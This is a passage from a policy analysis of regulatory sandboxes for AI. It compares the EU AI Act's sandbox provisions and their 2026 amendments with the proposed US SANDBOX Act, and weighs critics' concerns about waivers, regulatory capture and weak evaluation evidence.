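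Utah has a similar ambition. *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) describes how the state's Office of AI Policy lets companies test products under customised oversight while officials study where Utah might need more regulation. The state passed a law on mental health chatbots in 2025, after the office studied the subject. But officials can study a subject without exempting any company from the rules, so the law is not clear evidence that the exemptions taught them anything.

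Colombia's AI sandbox is more directly linked to new guidance. It explored how developers could build privacy into their systems from the start, and this work contributed to the country's first official guidelines on data protection and AI in 2024. This does not show that the guidelines are good or that Colombia needed a sandbox to write them.

### Could regulators learn as much without a sandbox?

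Some useful lessons do not require a representative sample, because a single product can show that a rule is ambiguous or fails to cover a case. The Airlock found, for example, that British device law does not specify whether or how firms may use synthetic data as evidence of compliance. Alaassar and colleagues' interviews with regulators from five jurisdictions, published in 2020, also suggest that contact with firms improves officials' understanding of new technology and of the limits of existing rules.

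The sample matters again when a regulator wants to know how common a problem is or whether a rule is worth keeping. It may also affect which gaps the regulator finds, because firms will more readily point out a rule that costs them money than a missing rule that would protect their customers. The Airlock seems to have mostly avoided this problem, since several of its recommendations would require manufacturers to do more, such as monitoring products more closely after they go on sale.

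Allen thinks innovation hubs could teach regulators much of what sandboxes do. She cites research suggesting that a sandbox helps firms only if staff give them a lot of attention, and infers that the guidance matters far more to firms than the waivers do and that much of the regulator's learning probably happens in a hub. A hub can also reach more firms, as the FCA's did in its first year. Allen's claim is plausible, but firms volunteer for hubs too, and nobody has really tested it. None of these studies measured what regulators learned from either hubs or sandboxes.

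Regulators cannot learn everything by talking to firms. The MHRA learned that clinicians relied too heavily on an AI device because someone looked at how they used it, and the regulator might never have learned this from the manufacturer alone. But the test does not seem to have required relaxing any rules, because doctors did not base decisions about patients on the AI's output.

Regulators do need to relax a rule to see what happens without it, for instance whether borrowers fare worse when a lender leaves out a required warning. A hub cannot provide this kind of learning. To tell whether the change caused the outcome, the regulator also needs a comparison group and an evaluation planned in advance, which few sandboxes have had.

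## Do the criticisms apply to AI sandboxes in the European Union and the United States?

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to provide an AI sandbox, but gives regulators no general power to waive the Act's requirements. In the United States, the Republican senator Ted Cruz has proposed a federal sandbox programme based on waivers. The objection to relaxing rules therefore applies mainly to the American plan. The objection to close contact between regulators and firms applies to both, and parts of the AI Act make it more serious.

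### How far the two plans have come

Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to open a sandbox. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, cites a count from August 2025, when only Spain had a sandbox running. Five other countries were setting one up, four had said they would, and sixteen had not announced any plans. Other countries may have opened sandboxes since then. Spain's sandbox began with 12 systems that the Act classes as high-risk because they could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. In December 2025 the Spanish authority published guidelines on complying with the Act, based on this experience.

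Less than a week before the deadline for member states to open sandboxes, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended it to 2 August 2027. The regulation also delays most of the rules on high-risk AI, the rules firms are most likely to want help with. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026), the rules for sensitive uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. A sandbox that opens on the last permitted day will have only four months to prepare firms for the first of these dates.

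Countries have also had to plan without the detailed common rules that the Commission must write. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) was a draft that would let small firms take part for free and let authorities recover costs from larger ones, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*. The Commission had still not adopted the rules in April 2026, and Marcelin noted that each country had to design its own sandbox and train its own staff. In July, legislators gave the Commission more questions to settle, including how data protection authorities should share in supervision.

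Cruz introduced his bill, the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750), in September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, which he chairs. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### What firms are excused from

A firm that enters an EU sandbox agrees with the national authority on a plan that sets out the aims, methods and time limit of the test. The authority advises the firm on how to meet the AI Act's requirements. Under the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, authorities may not fine the firm for breaking the Act if it keeps to the plan and the agreed terms and follows the guidance in good faith. The same protection covers other laws, such as data protection law, if the authority responsible for them helped supervise the test and gave guidance.

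This resembles the FCA's "no enforcement action" letter, but the protection comes from the statute, so a firm does not have to persuade an official to grant it, which removes one opportunity for favouritism. The quality of the guidance matters more, however. Suppose an authority wrongly tells a hiring company that its checks for discrimination are adequate. The authority cannot fine the company for following that advice, and it may be slow to admit its own mistake.

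The protection matters most when a firm tests on real people. The Act generally does not cover research and testing before a product goes on sale, so a company that tries out a system on old data in its own offices faces little legal risk under the Act even without the protection. But the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that this exclusion does not extend to tests in real-world conditions.

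The Act also directly relaxes one rule, the restriction in data protection law on reusing personal data for a new purpose. Article 59 lets a sandbox participant reuse such data to develop AI that serves a substantial public interest, for instance in health care, transport or energy. The firm must show that anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough, keep the data in a separate, protected environment and delete it afterwards. The work must not lead to decisions that affect the people whose data it uses. These conditions are strict, but they do not require the firm to get those people's consent.

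How much further a regulator may go is one of the most disputed questions about the Act. Article 57 tells authorities to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation in AI in the Union". On a narrow reading, this objective matters only where the law already leaves authorities a choice, such as how much documentation is enough. On a broader reading, an authority could knowingly let a firm test a system that does not yet meet the requirements, since it could not fine the firm anyway. The narrow reading fits the text better, because the same sentence keeps authorities within the limits of the law. Ringe would probably find that too rigid, because he wanted an experimentation clause. But even on the narrow reading, authorities must both supervise the industry and promote it, which is the conflict Ahern warned about.

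The SANDBOX Act would go much further. A company that develops or uses AI could ask to have a federal agency's rule waived or modified for its product. It would have to describe the expected benefits and risks and explain how it would limit the risks.

Cruz has answered critics that a sandbox "is not a free pass", because people who create or use AI would still have to follow the same laws as everyone else. That is true only of laws that have not been waived. A waiver is meant to free one company from a rule that still binds its competitors, so his reply does not answer Knight and Mitchell's objection about privilege. The better defence of the bill is that some federal rules predate modern AI and may assume that a human does the work. If such a rule no longer protects anyone, a waiver lets a useful product reach people before Congress or the agency changes the rule.

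### Who decides, and for how long

In the EU, national authorities choose the participants. Under *Article 58* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Commission's common rules must ensure that selection criteria are transparent and fair, that applicants get an answer within three months, and that sandboxes keep up with demand. If countries met demand, a place would no longer be a scarce privilege, and much of Knight and Mitchell's worry would disappear. But meeting demand would require many expert staff. The Act requires countries to provide sufficient resources but doesn't define "sufficient", and Marcelin expects some authorities to be much better equipped than others.

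Marcelin also warns that AI companies may deliberately choose the less stringent sandboxes. The incentive is stronger than it was among American states, because an Arizona sandbox helped a company only in Arizona, while Article 58 calls for taking part in one country's sandbox to have the same legal effects throughout the Union. A firm seeking approval to sell its product can also use its exit report, in which the authority describes the tests and their results. The bodies that certify and police AI products must take the report "positively into account" and speed up their assessment to a reasonable extent.

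A firm could therefore look for a lenient authority, do well in its sandbox and use the report across a market of 27 countries. Strict common rules or national criteria that favour local firms would make this harder. With so few sandboxes open, there is no evidence that firms are doing this. But it is a more plausible cause of a race to the bottom than the competition for publicity that Allen described in fintech, because the firm gains something commercially valuable.

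The exit report gives legal weight to the kind of endorsement that worried Allen in fintech. This is reasonable if the host tested the product thoroughly, since repeating good tests wastes money. If the host relied on the firm's own account, any errors in it could pass to the people who were supposed to check it.

The July amendments also let the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, open a sandbox at EU level. This sandbox would be for certain products, chiefly those whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, such as a chatbot that runs on its developer's own model. The AI Office is also the only body that enforces the Act for these products, so no other enforcer could take a different view of a company that the AI Office had hosted. Small firms get priority, but few of them build general-purpose models, so the applicants may well include the technology giants that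 Allen wanted to keep out of sandboxes.

The Act sets no maximum length for a sandbox test. The period must suit the complexity and scale of the project, and the authority may extend it. Canada's experience with crypto platforms suggests that this is a weak limit. Article 60 is stricter about real-world tests outside a sandbox, which it limits to six months, with one extension of up to six months available to the firm.

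Under the SANDBOX Act, a waiver would last two years, and a company could renew it for a total of up to ten years. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, would run the programme and send each application to the agency whose rule the company wanted waived. If the agency did not reply within 90 days, the office would presume that the agency had no objection. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the office, which could overrule the agency.

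Companies would have less reason than under the McHenry bill to look for the most lenient agency, since the White House could reverse a refusal. But influence over that single office would become far more valuable. An agency that expected to lose on appeal might also stop refusing, even when its own specialists saw a danger. Supporters can reply that agencies are often too protective of their own rules and that someone with a wider view should be able to correct them. This is a fair argument for independent review, but it is less convincing for review by a political office that has no responsibility for enforcing the rules it would set aside.

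The ten-year limit also seems too long for a trial. After ten years a company could have millions of customers, and an agency might find it even harder to end the special terms than Canada's regulators did.

### Who pays when a test goes wrong

In an EU sandbox, the firm remains liable for any damage the test causes to other people. If the firm's medical software injures a patient, the patient can claim compensation even though the authority cannot fine the firm. The authority must also make sure the firm deals with any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it can stop the test if the firm cannot do so.

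These are real protections, but a right to compensation is of little use to someone who never learns that an AI system harmed them. A rejected job applicant, for example, may not know that experimental software ranked the applications. Article 60 addresses this problem for tests outside sandboxes. It generally requires the firm to obtain informed consent, and it requires that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Inside a sandbox, the authority and the firm agree on the safeguards under Article 58. Allen's criticism of negotiated conditions applies here because the person affected takes no part in the negotiation.

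In July legislators widened real-world testing outside sandboxes. Firms can now test AI in a longer list of regulated products, including medical devices, before putting it on sale. A new Article 60a also lets member states allow such tests for products with their own safety regimes, such as cars and aircraft. Each country that does so must adopt a framework and notify the Commission before using it. These frameworks must include most of the conditions in Article 60, but they don't have to require the system's decisions to be reversible. This omission is understandable, because a car's decision to brake can't be reversed, but it means that other safeguards have to be strong enough to prevent an accident.

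In the United States, a waiver could make it harder for an injured customer to win in court. American courts often treat the breach of a safety rule as evidence of negligence, but a company with a waiver could argue that the rule did not apply to it. The FCA conceded that its own sandbox had a similar drawback.

### What the public would learn

The AI Act lists evidence-based regulatory learning among the aims of a sandbox. National authorities must send the AI Office an annual report on incidents, lessons and possible changes to the Act, and publish either the report or an abstract. The first report is due one year after a sandbox opens. If a country waits until August 2027 to open its sandbox, its first report will be due in August 2028, when the last of the high-risk rules take effect.

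Outsiders would learn much more from the exit reports on individual firms, but an authority can publish one only if the firm explicitly agrees. Even the Commission needs the firm's consent to read it. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a start-up will not show a regulator its unfinished product if competitors can read about the faults. But firms with good results are more likely to agree to publication, so the published reports will probably make the tested systems look better than they were. An authority could reduce this bias by always publishing a short account of what failed, without naming the firm. Articles 57 and 58 also do not require a comparison group or an independent evaluation, which Ranchordás considers essential to learning from an experiment.

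The SANDBOX Act would have the White House office report to Congress every year on the waivers. These reports could help Congress find outdated rules. If twenty companies need relief from the same requirement, it deserves review. But the number of requests would not show how many people the rule protects.

### The recommendation of December 2026

The recommendation that member states agreed on 4 December does not change the AI Act's sandboxes. The Commission had proposed it on 9 September for areas "not yet covered by EU legislation", according to Europalov. The legal scholar Nikita Divissenko still thinks it matters. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up, which could help build a shared European culture of innovation.

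According to The Brussels Times, the Council's statement explicitly allows temporary exemptions from legal requirements. In this respect the recommendation is closer to the original fintech model than the AI Act is. Under the recommendation, countries should also set clear conditions on eligibility and liability, and have procedures for stopping a test that fails or could cause harm.

More usefully, the recommendation includes guidance on collecting and analysing results, and encourages countries to develop ways of evaluating sandboxes together. Governments have rarely evaluated sandboxes well, so this could answer part of the complaint about evidence. But the Commission itself prepared no impact assessment for the proposal, according to the Dutch government's file in 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026). An assessment is less important for a non-binding text, but it could have examined whether ten years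 of sandboxes had benefited the public.

### Allen's case against AI sandboxes

In 2025 Allen extended her criticism from fintech to AI, arguing in part that generative AI offered the public too little to justify relaxing rules for it. AI systems are now far more capable than they were when she wrote, and many more people rely on them for skilled work, so a policymaker in late 2026 can't reasonably reject an AI sandbox on the ground that the technology has little to offer.

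This progress does not show that AI companies need exemptions. Most of it took place without any federal sandbox, which suggests that federal rules were not a serious obstacle. Those rules may matter more in medicine, finance or transport, where they are stricter and may prevent a company from selling a useful product at all. A company that wants a waiver should therefore have to show that a particular rule blocks a particular benefit, rather than rely on the general promise of AI.

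The rest of Allen's argument does not depend on how useful AI is. Her warning about cognitive capture probably applies more strongly to AI than to fintech, because a regulator may find it harder to check an AI company's explanations. A financial supervisor can work out what a customer will pay by reading the loan contract, but an official who wants to know why a large model gave a particular answer may have to ask its developer, who sometimes does not know either. More capable systems make this worse, because a regulator needs better experts to test them and has to compete with AI companies to hire those experts.

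Her complaint about the lack of evidence also applies to AI sandboxes, where a favourable exit report could also quickly go out of date. A company may replace the model inside its product soon after the test, or even during it, and the new version may fail in cases that the old one handled well, even if it is better on average. The British AI Airlock shows that an AI sandbox can produce specific and useful findings, but nobody has yet shown that AI sandboxes leave the public better off.

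Allen's argument still counts more against the SANDBOX Act than against the EU's plan. If she is right that guidance helps firms much more than waivers do, the EU's sandboxes could provide most of the benefit while leaving nearly all the rules in place. The SANDBOX Act would concentrate on waivers, which are the riskier part of a sandbox and, on her reading of the evidence, the less useful part.
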